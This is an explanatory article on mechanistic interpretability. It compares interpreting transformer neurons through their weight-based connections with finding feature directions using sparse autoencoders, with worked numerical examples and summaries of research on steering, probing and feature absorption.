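# Interpreting neurons by their connections, compared with finding feature directions

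## Neurons, connections and directions in a transformer

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Training adjusts a language model's weights, which are billions of numbers, until the model predicts text well. Because nobody writes the model's rules by hand, researchers have to work out afterwards what the weights do. To do this, they need to divide the network into pieces and explain what each piece does.

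One family of methods for interpreting a neural network describes each neuron, the network's smallest computing part, by its connections: which earlier parts feed it, which later parts it feeds, and what changes when someone alters it. Another family treats the activity of a whole layer as a point in a high-dimensional space and looks for directions that represent something recognisable, whether or not any neuron lines up with them. Both depend on a few facts about the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

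### A running sum

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A table called the embedding maps each token to a vector, a list of numbers that is hundreds long in small models and tens of thousands long in the largest. A stack of layers then modifies the vector, and a final matrix, the unembedding, converts the result into scores called logits. Each position has one logit for every token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit means that token is more likely to come next.

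All the modifications are additions. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the vector at one token position after layer *i* as

r(i) = r(i−1) + a(i) + m(i)

where r(0) is the embedding, a(i) is what the layer's attention block adds and m(i) is what its MLP block adds (MLP stands for multilayer perceptron). The running total r is the residual stream. Attention blocks consist of several heads, which move information from one token position to another. MLP blocks work on each position separately, and they hold about two thirds of the model's weights.

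Since the residual stream is a sum, each term can be followed separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) begins with the simplest term, the original embedding, which reaches the unembedding without passing through any layer. Along that path the model can only predict the next token from the current one, which is enough to put "Obama" after "Barack". The rest of the logits comes from what the attention heads and MLP blocks add to the stream.

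### What one neuron does

An MLP block typically has about four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Gemma-2-2B, a small model by current standards, has 239,616 of them in all, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Each neuron has an input vector u and an output vector v, both as long as the stream. If x is the stream at some position, then (leaving out bias terms and a rescaling step)

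activation = f(u · x)

and the neuron adds activation × v to the stream. The dot product u · x multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when x points roughly the way u does. The function f is a fixed nonlinearity. The simplest common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Researchers say that the neuron reads the direction u and writes the direction v, a figure of speech for this arithmetic.

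*Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) gives an example in which the incoming vector is (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) and the neuron's input weights are (0.34, −0.02, 1.01). The products sum to 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged because it is positive. For the same input, a second neuron with weights (−3.33, −4.50, −0.92) has a sum of about −3.02, which ReLU sets to zero.

Most recent models use a gated version with two input vectors. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the form found in Llama and OLMo:

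activation = Swish(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g is the gate vector, u is the linear input vector, and Swish is a smooth function similar to ReLU that dips slightly below zero for weakly negative inputs. Gemma uses a nearly identical function. Suppose g represents that a verb is expected next, and u and v both represent the word "review". When the stream doesn't indicate that a verb is coming, the gate is near zero and the neuron adds almost nothing. When a verb is expected, the neuron adds more "review" if the word is already a candidate, but if the stream points away from "review", u · x is negative and the neuron pushes the stream further away.

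A ReLU neuron can only add its output vector, while a gated neuron can add or subtract it depending on the context. Describing a gated neuron as "active" therefore doesn't specify whether it added or subtracted the vector.

### How distant neurons connect

A neuron in layer 3 is connected to a neuron in layer 20 only through the residual stream, since no weight joins them directly. The first neuron adds its output to the stream, and that output stays in the sum that the second neuron reads.

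Suppose Feucht and Bau's neuron has the output vector (1, 0, −2). With an activation of 0.666, it adds (0.666, 0, −1.332) to the stream, which moves from (0.2, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.866, 0.4, −0.732). Suppose also that a ReLU neuron in a later layer has the input vector (0, 0, 1), so it reads only the third number. If the first neuron were inactive, the later one would receive 0.6 and fire. Instead it receives −0.732 and stays off, so the first neuron inhibits the second. Elhage and colleagues call the strength of such an implicit link a virtual weight. It is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input vector, which here is −2.

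In a real model, one neuron's effect on another depends on more than the virtual weight between them. Each block rescales the stream before reading it, by a factor that depends on everything in the stream, so the same virtual weight has a larger effect on some inputs than on others. Blocks between the two neurons may respond to what the first one wrote and pass on a further effect. They may also remove what it wrote. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons write roughly the negative of what they read, which would free space in the stream. Only attention heads can carry the effect between token positions. Many neurons also share the stream. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the neurons that have already written to it outnumber its dimensions by about 100 to 1, and about as many have yet to read from it.

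Researchers test whether a unit matters by removing it, which they call ablation. They replace its activation with zero, or with its average over many inputs (since zero can be a value the unit rarely takes), and see what changes. Feucht and Bau describe a unit that responded to snow in a network that classifies photographs of scenes. Setting this unit to zero cut the network's accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10%.

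A circuit is a small set of units and connections that together produce some behaviour. The essay *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes an early example from the image classifier InceptionV1, in which one neuron detects cars. Its incoming weights make it respond to window detectors in the upper part of its field of view and wheel detectors in the lower part.

### Why a neuron may be the wrong piece

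The architecture gives some reason to hope that more neurons will be easy to interpret, like the car neuron. The nonlinearity f acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons as special axes among all the directions in which one could measure the layer. Researchers call such a set of axes a privileged basis. The residual stream has none, at least in theory. One could rotate the whole stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to compensate, and have a model that behaves identically even though every number in the stream has changed. There is therefore less reason to expect a single number in the stream to have a meaning of its own than to expect this of a single neuron.

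Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, an informal note of 2022, compares this with computer memory. Processors operate on bytes, which encourages programs to keep related information together in a byte instead of scattering it over unrelated bits. (Practice is untidier than theory here. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, examined evidence that the stream's coordinates do have special significance in trained models, and provisionally blamed Adam, the standard training algorithm, which normalises each coordinate separately.)

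A privileged basis makes it reasonable to hope that each neuron has a single meaning, but many neurons have several. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic. They make it harder to label neurons by what activates them, and they may make it even harder to trace connections. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relations that can't be considered individually.

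The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (properties of the input) than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. In the simplest case, a network stores two features in one dimension, the first as a positive number and the second as a negative one. Applying ReLU to the stored number recovers the first feature, and applying ReLU to its negative recovers the second. If only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, the stored number is 0.8 and both readings are correct. If both are present, at 0.8 and 0.5, the stored number is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the first feature is read as 0.3 and the second as 0. The scheme therefore works well only if the two features rarely occur together.

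Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed that networks can learn arrangements of this kind without anyone designing them. They trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were always active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were mostly absent, it represented more of them, using directions that were not all at right angles, and the nonlinearity filtered out some of the resulting interference. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but for exponentially many at nearly right angles.

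Toy networks show only that superposition can happen. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied seven real language models by training small classifiers to detect a feature from a handful of neurons at a time. In early layers, they found neurons that each fired on many unrelated word sequences, so a compound such as "social security" was represented by a combination of neurons rather than a single one. In middle layers, they found neurons that seemed to respond to one broad property, such as the text being Python code, though they did not claim to have shown conclusively that any neuron represents only one feature.

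Superposition and polysemantic neurons are different things, though people often confuse them. If a layer has more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemantic neurons don't imply superposition, as the post *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* stresses, because a layer could have no more features than neurons and still store them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons. Bricken and colleagues give another example. Take one neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, each with its own correct next token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model is certain a quarter of the time and otherwise guesses among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two contexts, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69. Training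 for prediction can therefore produce polysemantic neurons even without superposition.

### Two ways of saying what a unit is

A unit, whether a neuron or a direction, can be described in two different ways. One is to describe when it is active, or which property its direction marks, such as Korean text. The other is to describe what drives it and what it changes, including which earlier units raise or lower its activation and which tokens it makes more likely. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review by some thirty researchers, recommends explaining both what activates a component and what follows from its activation.

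Descriptions of the first kind are easier to produce, usually by collecting the inputs that activate the unit most and looking for what they have in common, but they are also easy to get wrong. The review cites an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same directions markedly different meanings depending on which dataset supplied the examples. Some units also have no simple description in terms of the inputs that activate them. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports one such direction in Gemma 2 9B, which makes the model produce words to do with reputation. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) found that descriptions written from activating inputs often missed the unit's effect on the output. Descriptions written from the unit's effects captured this better, and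 combining the two kinds worked best overall.

Connections are hard to interpret by themselves. Olah compares them to a line of computer code, y = x + 5, which means nothing to a reader who does not know what x and y are, though what they are ultimately depends on how the program uses them. Similarly, a weight of −2 between two neurons is uninformative until someone knows what at least one of them represents. Interpreting neurons by their connections therefore has to start from something already understood, such as the model's input or output tokens.

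*Zoom In* held both views at once. Its first claim is that features are the basic units of neural networks and correspond to directions, where a direction is any weighted combination of the neurons in a layer and may be a single neuron. Its second is that weights connect features to form circuits, which one can study just as rigorously. (A third, that similar features and circuits recur across different networks, rested on evidence that the authors themselves called anecdotal.)

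The essay's best-developed example, a family of neurons that detect curves, uses evidence from both activity and connections. Four of its seven arguments concern activity. Curves appear in the images optimised to excite the neurons, in the photographs that excite them most, and in the synthetic drawings that excite them. As a curve rotates, one neuron's activity falls while that of the neuron for the next orientation rises. The other three arguments concern connections. The incoming weights combine shorter curves into a longer one, with positive weights from detectors of similar orientation and negative weights from detectors of opposed orientation. The curve detectors feed into neurons that detect shapes such as circles and spirals. Finally, the researchers set the weights by hand according to their own account and got neurons that behaved much like the originals. This result is unlikely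 to be an accident, and exciting images alone could not provide the same evidence.

The connections also revealed superposition. In InceptionV1, the layer after the clean car detector has no equally clean detector for cars. The weights instead spread the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs.

### The turn to learned directions

Language models weakened the case for interpreting neurons individually. Elhage and colleagues reported in 2021 that they had made little progress in interpreting MLP neurons, except for some about 5% of the way through the model that respond to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings. In a later attempt to automate the work, GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the roughly 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model, but only 5,203 explanations (under 2%) captured more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity. *Superposition is not “just”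 neuron polysemanticity* cites this figure as typical of such efforts. The result is evidence against relying on short explanations as well as against interpreting individual neurons.

Bricken and colleagues first tried to train models without superposition, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time, but still got polysemantic neurons. They then left the model as it was and trained a second small network, a sparse autoencoder, to find directions in its activations. They judged a direction by the same two criteria as *Zoom In*, whether one can say when it is active and whether its downstream effects fit that account. But they trained the autoencoder only on activations and checked the effects afterwards. In 2025 Sharkey and colleagues described this family of methods as the most popular way of dividing up a network without labelled examples. Arora and colleagues have since disputed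 the premise of these methods, arguing that earlier comparisons measured neurons in the wrong place, after the MLP's output matrix, where the privileged basis is already gone.

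## How sparse autoencoders find feature directions, and what they leave out

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network with one hidden layer. Researchers run text through a trained language model and train the SAE to reproduce the activations it receives from one place in that model. The SAE's hidden layer is much wider than its input, so it could easily copy the activations if it used all its hidden units at once. Training therefore penalises it for using many of them on any one input.

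### From an activation to a sparse code

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues write the standard version as follows, where x is the activation and f is a nonlinearity such as ReLU:

code: z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

reconstruction: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss: ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁, averaged over many inputs

The encoder turns the activation into a code z, which has one number per hidden unit, most of them zero. Each hidden unit also has a direction, stored as a column of W_dec. The decoder reconstructs the activation by multiplying each direction by its unit's number in z and adding the results. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the original activation and the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the numbers in z, multiplied by a constant λ that sets how strongly the loss penalizes active units. A hidden unit together with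 its direction is one entry in the SAE's dictionary. Researchers usually call this entry an SAE feature, whether or not it matches anything the model represents.

Suppose a layer has two gated neurons, whose activations can be negative, and represents Korean text by the direction (0.8, 0.6), academic citations by (−0.6, 0.8) and HTTP requests by (0, −1). Korean text at strength 2 gives the second neuron an activation of 1.2, but so do citations at strength 1.5, so we can't tell them apart from that neuron alone.

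Suppose an SAE has found the three directions and uses them in both its encoder and decoder, with ReLU and no biases. Korean text at strength 2 produces the activation (1.6, 1.2). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, 0 and −1.2, and ReLU turns the last into zero, so the code is (2, 0, 0). The decoder returns 2 × (0.8, 0.6) = (1.6, 1.2), which matches the activation exactly. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

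If an HTTP request is also present, at strength 1, the activation is (1.6, 0.2) and the code is (1.4, 0, 0), which doesn't include the HTTP request. The reconstruction is (1.12, 0.84), the squared error is 0.64 and the loss is 0.78. Like superposition, this SAE works well only if the features rarely occur together.

The penalty also makes the code too small, even for Korean text alone. A code of 1.95 would give a loss of 0.0025 + 0.195 = 0.1975, slightly better than the 0.2 for the correct code of 2. Many newer SAEs avoid this by limiting how many entries are active, a count known as L0, instead of penalising their sum. TopK SAEs keep only the *k* largest numbers in the code, and JumpReLU SAEs set to zero any number below a learned threshold.

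Real SAEs are far larger. Korznikov and colleagues trained theirs on the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, which has 2,304 dimensions. Each SAE had 73,728 entries, of which 80 to 320 were active at a time. Training each one took about 12 hours on one GPU.

### Labels and handles

Training gives each entry a direction but no name, so researchers have a language model label it from the texts that activate it most. Korznikov and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such texts per entry. They then gave a second copy of GPT-4o-mini the label and 100 texts, half of which activated the entry, and had it predict which ones did. Labels for 200 randomly chosen entries scored 0.90 on average, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

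Averages of this kind can make an SAE look more readable than it is, because an entry that is almost never active counts as much as one that is active all the time. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind, imagine an SAE in which most entries each mark one specific pair of adjacent tokens, while a few unreadable entries do all the reconstruction. This SAE would score very well, so they recommend weighting each entry's score by how often it is active.

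Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are attractive because they find readable units without anyone having to say in advance what to look for, and without tying those units to neurons. Bricken and colleagues demonstrated the method on small transformers, as did *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), and others soon extended it to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) provided independent evidence that directions can be more readable than neurons. They scored directions in an image classifier by how similar the images that activated them most strongly were, and directions from k-means, a simple clustering method, scored higher than individual neurons. The k-means directions also scored higher than those from an SAE, so this is better evidence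 for directions than for SAEs.

Researchers can also use an SAE feature to change the model's behaviour, which they call steering. To set entry *j* to a chosen strength α without changing anything else, they replace the activation x with x + (α − z_j) d_j, where d_j is the entry's direction. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, did something similar with an entry for hair in a Gemma 2 model. At a suitable strength, the model described a girl with messy hair where it would otherwise have described a woman in black. At too high a strength, it only repeated the word "hair".

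### What the reconstruction misses

The usual measure of reconstruction is explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for an SAE that always outputs the average activation. One of Korznikov and colleagues' SAEs, with 160 active entries, reached 0.85. The part an SAE fails to reconstruct can affect how well classifiers work. Smith and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful requests, some on the original activations and others on an SAE's reconstructions. They compared them by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Using reconstructions lowered AUROC by only 0.002 on test data similar to the training data, but by 0.048 on new kinds of prompts.

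Scale may explain part of this, since OpenAI's study *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that reconstruction error falls along a power law as training compute grows. But the study warns against comparing SAEs of different sizes by their error, because a larger dictionary makes a low error easier to reach.

A low error doesn't show that the directions are right, either. Korznikov and colleagues tested this on artificial data built from 3,200 known random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance. Three recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions, almost all of them common ones, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, while another type found 3 of the 3,200.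 The design of the SAE evidently matters a great deal, which gives defenders of SAEs some hope, but researchers could not have used explained variance to determine which design to trust.

### Splitting and absorption

Even a correct set of directions would not settle how finely to divide them. As a dictionary grows, an entry for mathematics may split into entries for algebra and geometry. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one entry for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens that begin with a capital "L". They don't consider this a serious problem, because both entries are easy to identify and the finer division is sometimes more useful.

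Absorption is a worse problem. Suppose a model represents both "starts with S" and the word "short", in directions at right angles. An SAE with one entry for each needs both entries whenever "short" appears, each at a strength of 1, for a total of 2. If the "short" entry instead had a direction halfway between the two, it could rebuild the activation just as well on its own at a strength of √2, about 1.41, which lowers the penalty on total strength. The "starts with S" entry would then stay off for "short" but still respond to other words that start with S.

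Chanin and colleagues produced this in a toy SAE by making one feature occur only when another did. They also found it in Gemma Scope, the SAEs that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma 2 models. One entry there seemed to mean "starts with S" but was inactive on "short", while a second entry, for the word itself, was active. Ablating the second entry strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter. Ablating it had no significant effect if they first removed its component in the "starts with S" direction, so the second entry had been supplying the first-letter information in place of the first.

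They found absorption in all of the several hundred language-model SAEs they tested, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. An entry that misses cases in this way is a poor detector for anything that has to be caught every time, such as deception, and its label doesn't show which cases it misses. Smith and colleagues think that Matryoshka SAEs, a newer variant, have made substantial progress on absorption. They may be right, but Matryoshka SAEs were among those that recovered only 7 to 9% of the true directions in Korznikov and colleagues' test.

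### Readable features from random networks

Readable labels alone don't show that an SAE has found what a model learned, because SAEs trained on a model that has learned nothing can produce them too. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia language models with random numbers that had the same mean and variance, then trained SAEs on the randomized models. In many settings, the labels scored about as well as those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only in a separate control, which kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared.

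Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference between trained and random networks, but in single-layer models. Heap and colleagues likewise found that the gap was larger in small models and narrowed as they grew. One explanation they suggest is that text already consists of many properties that rarely occur together, and that a random network largely preserves this structure. In that case, the labels would accurately describe the text, but we could learn little about the model from them.

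In trained models, a typical feature activated on more varied tokens in deeper layers, but in random models, features still activated mostly on one or a few specific tokens. So SAEs do pick up something that the model has learned, but the standard score doesn't measure it.

Korznikov and colleagues randomised the SAE instead of the model. In their most successful version, each decoder direction started at random and could move only until its cosine similarity with its starting point fell to 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle). The labels scored 0.88, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs, and included "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". These SAEs also did as well as ordinary ones at editing facts, which was tested by, for example, trying to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving the city's language as French.

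This result is less damaging than it looks, because the SAE can still learn a good deal. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions are almost at right angles, so a direction with this much freedom can reach a similarity of 0.6 with any target. The "starts with S" entry had about the same similarity to the best direction for its concept. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the decoder completely, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 and the editing score fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6. Those scores are still uncomfortably high for random directions. The researchers present their findings as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

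### Against simple probes

Researchers can also judge SAEs by whether they help with a task that people care about for other reasons. The usual comparison is with a linear probe, a classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect one property in a model's activations. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 datasets. Their SAE probes used at most 128 entries, chosen because their average activity differed most between positive and negative examples. They expected this to help when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the data.

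The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes would help someone who already had five ordinary methods and chose among them on validation data. On average, adding them brought no meaningful gain, and with plenty of clean data it made results slightly worse. SAE probes also tended to do worse when the test data differed from the training data. One SAE entry detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUROC of 0.99, but scored only 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French.

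The results depended heavily on how much effort Kantamneni and colleagues put into the alternatives. SAE probes beat ordinary probes on 2.2% of datasets when the ordinary probes read only the last token. That figure rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could use every token, then fell to 8.7% when the ordinary probes could too. Kantamneni and colleagues point out that even a perfect list of the model's features might give a probe only a small advantage, so the results are stronger evidence about whether SAEs are useful for probing than about whether they find real features.

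Smith and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in Google DeepMind's 2025 report. They trained probes to recognise harmful requests, including ones disguised by jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks that the probes had not seen. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999. No single SAE feature could fit even the training data. Probes using about 20 features could fit it, but they did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

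The team isn't sure why. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would have struggled, or the SAEs may have missed the relevant directions. The experiment and negative results from other groups led Google DeepMind to give fundamental SAE research a lower priority. The team kept SAEs as a tool, though, and thought others should continue to work on them.

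SAEs did help the team in one way, by exposing a flaw in their data. In an early version, an SAE entry for question marks separated harmless prompts from harmful ones very well, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers doubt that they would have noticed this from linear probes alone. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue more generally that SAEs may be a poor way to act on known concepts but a powerful way to discover ones that nobody thought to look for. This fits most of the evidence, though Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in their own datasets with ordinary probes once they knew to look.

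### Against simple steering

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, tested detection and steering on 500 concepts at each of four places in two Gemma 2 models. The concepts came from existing labels of SAE features. For steering, a language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on fluency, following the instruction and including the concept. The researchers combined the ratings so that a low score on any one of them greatly reduced the overall score.

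| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of finetuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between average activations with and without the concept | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
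| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The two SAE rows show that many of the labels were poor. Choosing features by their performance on examples instead of by their labels raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917, so the SAEs often did contain a suitable feature. This did not improve steering. A direction that detects a concept does not necessarily make the model produce it. The linear probe shows this more clearly, since it was among the best at detecting concepts but worse than the SAEs at steering.

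Arad and colleagues defend SAEs by distinguishing entries that mainly respond to particular input tokens from those that mainly promote particular output tokens. They found that few entries do both. The first kind dominates early layers and the second dominates late ones. They therefore scored each entry by how much amplifying it raised the probability of its associated tokens, and discarded those with low scores. At one layer of the larger Gemma model, the remaining entries reached 0.546, compared with 0.191 in AxBench.

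Some of that gain had other causes, because the same features scored 0.293 in Arad and colleagues' own set-up before any filtering. Filtering also leaves fewer concepts to steer. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) has a similar limitation. They matched entries to topic tags on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, kept the 50 best matches per forum, and got steering results close to LoRA's on several forums, though still below prompting. Their result shows that some SAE features have the effects their labels suggest, but not that such a feature exists for every concept a user has in mind.

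Later work also had mixed results. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested features chosen for their relevance to a task and their effect on the output. It reports that the share of these features that failed to respond even at the highest steering strength tried ranged from 2.7% at layer 20 of a 9-billion-parameter model to 46% at layer 36. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activity best matches a behaviour are often not the best for steering towards it. It proposes also using related features into which the concept may have split.

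### What the objective leaves out

Training a standard SAE doesn't take into account how its features affect the model's output, so Arad and colleagues had to measure those effects separately. The loss depends only on the activation, the reconstruction and the code. Replacing every later layer of the model would change neither the loss nor the dictionary.

In the example with two neurons, the SAE missed an HTTP request and returned (1.12, 0.84) instead of (1.6, 0.2). If later layers respond only to the first neuron, the error of 0.64 in the second is harmless, but the loss still includes all of it. More seriously, minimizing the loss can remove a feature that affects the model's answer. With λ = 0.1, the loss for a single feature is lowest when its code is 0.05 below its true strength, so the best code for any feature weaker than 0.05 is zero. This is true even if a later neuron has a very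 large weight on that direction and the model's answer depends on it.

Labels have the same gap, since they come from the texts that activate an entry. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, object that even an accurate label of this kind cannot specify how suppressing the feature would change the model's computation. That depends on the weights that connect the feature's direction to later layers. Connection-based methods start from these weights, which are available without any additional training.

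## Measuring how strongly one neuron feeds another

The virtual weight between two neurons in a language model is the dot product of one neuron's output vector and the other's input vector. Anyone with a copy of the model can compute it without running the model. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons and about 623 million pairs in which one neuron comes early enough to feed the other. Every pair has a virtual weight, so the full list is of little use without a way to tell which entries matter.

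### Expanding a neuron's input

A neuron's pre-activation is the number passed to its nonlinearity. In the simplest case, this is u · x plus a constant. At any token, we can write the stream x as the embedding plus c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + …, where each c is the activation of one earlier unit at that token and each v is that unit's fixed output vector.

Attention fits the same form. An attention block joins its heads' results into one list of numbers, multiplies each number by a fixed column of its output matrix, and adds the results to the residual stream. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, therefore treat each number in the list as the activation of an additional unit. GPT-2 small has 768 of these attention units in each layer.

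The expansion also has to include the rescaling of the stream, which researchers call normalisation. GPT-2 subtracts the average of the vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned constant and adds another. Everything except the division works the same way on every input, so researchers can build it into the neuron's weights and bias in advance, which they call folding. That leaves

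pre-activation = (c₁(u · v₁) + c₂(u · v₂) + …) / Z + b

Here u is the input vector after folding, b is the bias, and Z is the standard deviation of the stream's entries at that token. The embeddings count as units whose activation is always 1. Each u · v is a virtual weight, which stays constant after training, while the activations and Z change from token to token.

The contributions add up exactly to the pre-activation, but the equation counts only direct contributions. If a neuron in layer 3 feeds one in layer 10, which then feeds one in layer 20, the layer 3 neuron's indirect effect is counted as part of the layer 10 neuron's contribution. An attention unit's contribution also doesn't show where its value came from, because attention mixes information from other tokens in proportions that depend on the text.

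All the inputs to a neuron share the same Z at a given token, so Z doesn't affect which input contributes most. It can still change the pre-activation a good deal. Llama and Qwen use a simpler normalisation, in which Z is the root mean square of the stream's entries. Suppose the stream is (2, 0, 1, 0) and the neuron's input vector is (1, 0, 2, 0). Their dot product is 4 and Z is about 1.12, so the pre-activation is about 3.58. If an earlier unit adds (0, 0, 0, 4), its virtual weight to the neuron is zero, but Z rises to about 2.29 and the pre-activation falls to about 1.75. In a real stream, thousands of units write to hundreds of dimensions, so one unit will usually have a much smaller effect on Z.

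A gated neuron has two input vectors, and each needs its own expansion, so every upstream unit has two virtual weights to the neuron. The neuron multiplies the two results, so the effect of a contribution to one depends on the value of the other.

### A large weight on a steady unit

The virtual weight alone can be misleading about what drives a neuron. In an example that ignores normalisation, a target neuron reads (1, 0, 2, 0). Neuron A writes (1, 1, 1, 0), so its virtual weight to the target is 1 + 0 + 2 + 0 = 3. Neuron C writes (2, 0, −0.5, 0), so its virtual weight is 2 + 0 − 1 + 0 = 1. By this measure, A feeds the target three times as strongly as C.

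But suppose A's activation stays close to 1, with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 0.1). A then contributes about 3 to the target on every input, so adding 3 to the target's bias instead would have almost the same effect. C's activation has a variance of 0.5 (a standard deviation of about 0.71), so when the target's pre-activation differs between two tokens, C is more likely than A to be the reason.

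Knittel and Pfister's relevance score takes this into account:

relevance = (virtual weight)² × variance of the activation

This is the variance of the unit's contribution. (In their experiments, they divide each activation by Z before taking the variance.) A scores 3² × 0.01 = 0.09 and C scores 1² × 0.5 = 0.5, so C now ranks above A.

| | Neuron A | Neuron C |
|---|---|---|
| Output vector | (1, 1, 1, 0) | (2, 0, −0.5, 0) |
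| Virtual weight to the target | 3 | 1 |
| Cosine with the target's input vector | 0.77 | 0.22 |
| Variance of activation | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Relevance score | 0.09 | 0.5 |

Squaring removes the sign, so one has to check the virtual weight to see whether a unit excites or inhibits the target. The score also considers each unit separately. If two units always fire together and their contributions cancel, both can have high scores even though the pair has no effect. Many units with low scores can matter if their contributions rise and fall together.

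### A map made from weights alone

The relevance score needs activations from a sample of text. A measure that uses only the weights is cheaper and doesn't depend on the choice of text, and Elhage and colleagues defined one for attention heads in 2021. A head computes a query at the current token and compares it with keys at earlier tokens to decide where to attend. It then copies information, called values, from the tokens it attends to. An earlier head can affect a later one through its queries, its keys or its values. For each route, let W be the matrix with which the earlier head writes and R the matrix with which the later head reads. The composition score is

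‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

where ‖ ‖ means the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score is zero when the later head reads nothing that the earlier one writes.

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, renames this the coupling coefficient and applies it to every writer and reader in a model, including neurons, embeddings and the unembedding. For two neurons, W and R are single vectors, and the coefficient is the absolute cosine between them, which equals the absolute value of the virtual weight divided by the product of the vectors' lengths.

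Dividing by the lengths puts all kinds of pairs on one scale and gives an exact chance level. If the two directions are random, the squared coefficient averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions in the stream. GPT-2 small has 768, so a typical cosine between random directions is about 0.036. In the four-dimensional example, the chance level is 0.25. A's squared cosine is 0.6 and C's is 0.05, so A looks connected to the target and C does not. This is the opposite of the relevance ranking. The coefficient also doesn't account for a neuron with a longer output vector changing the stream more.

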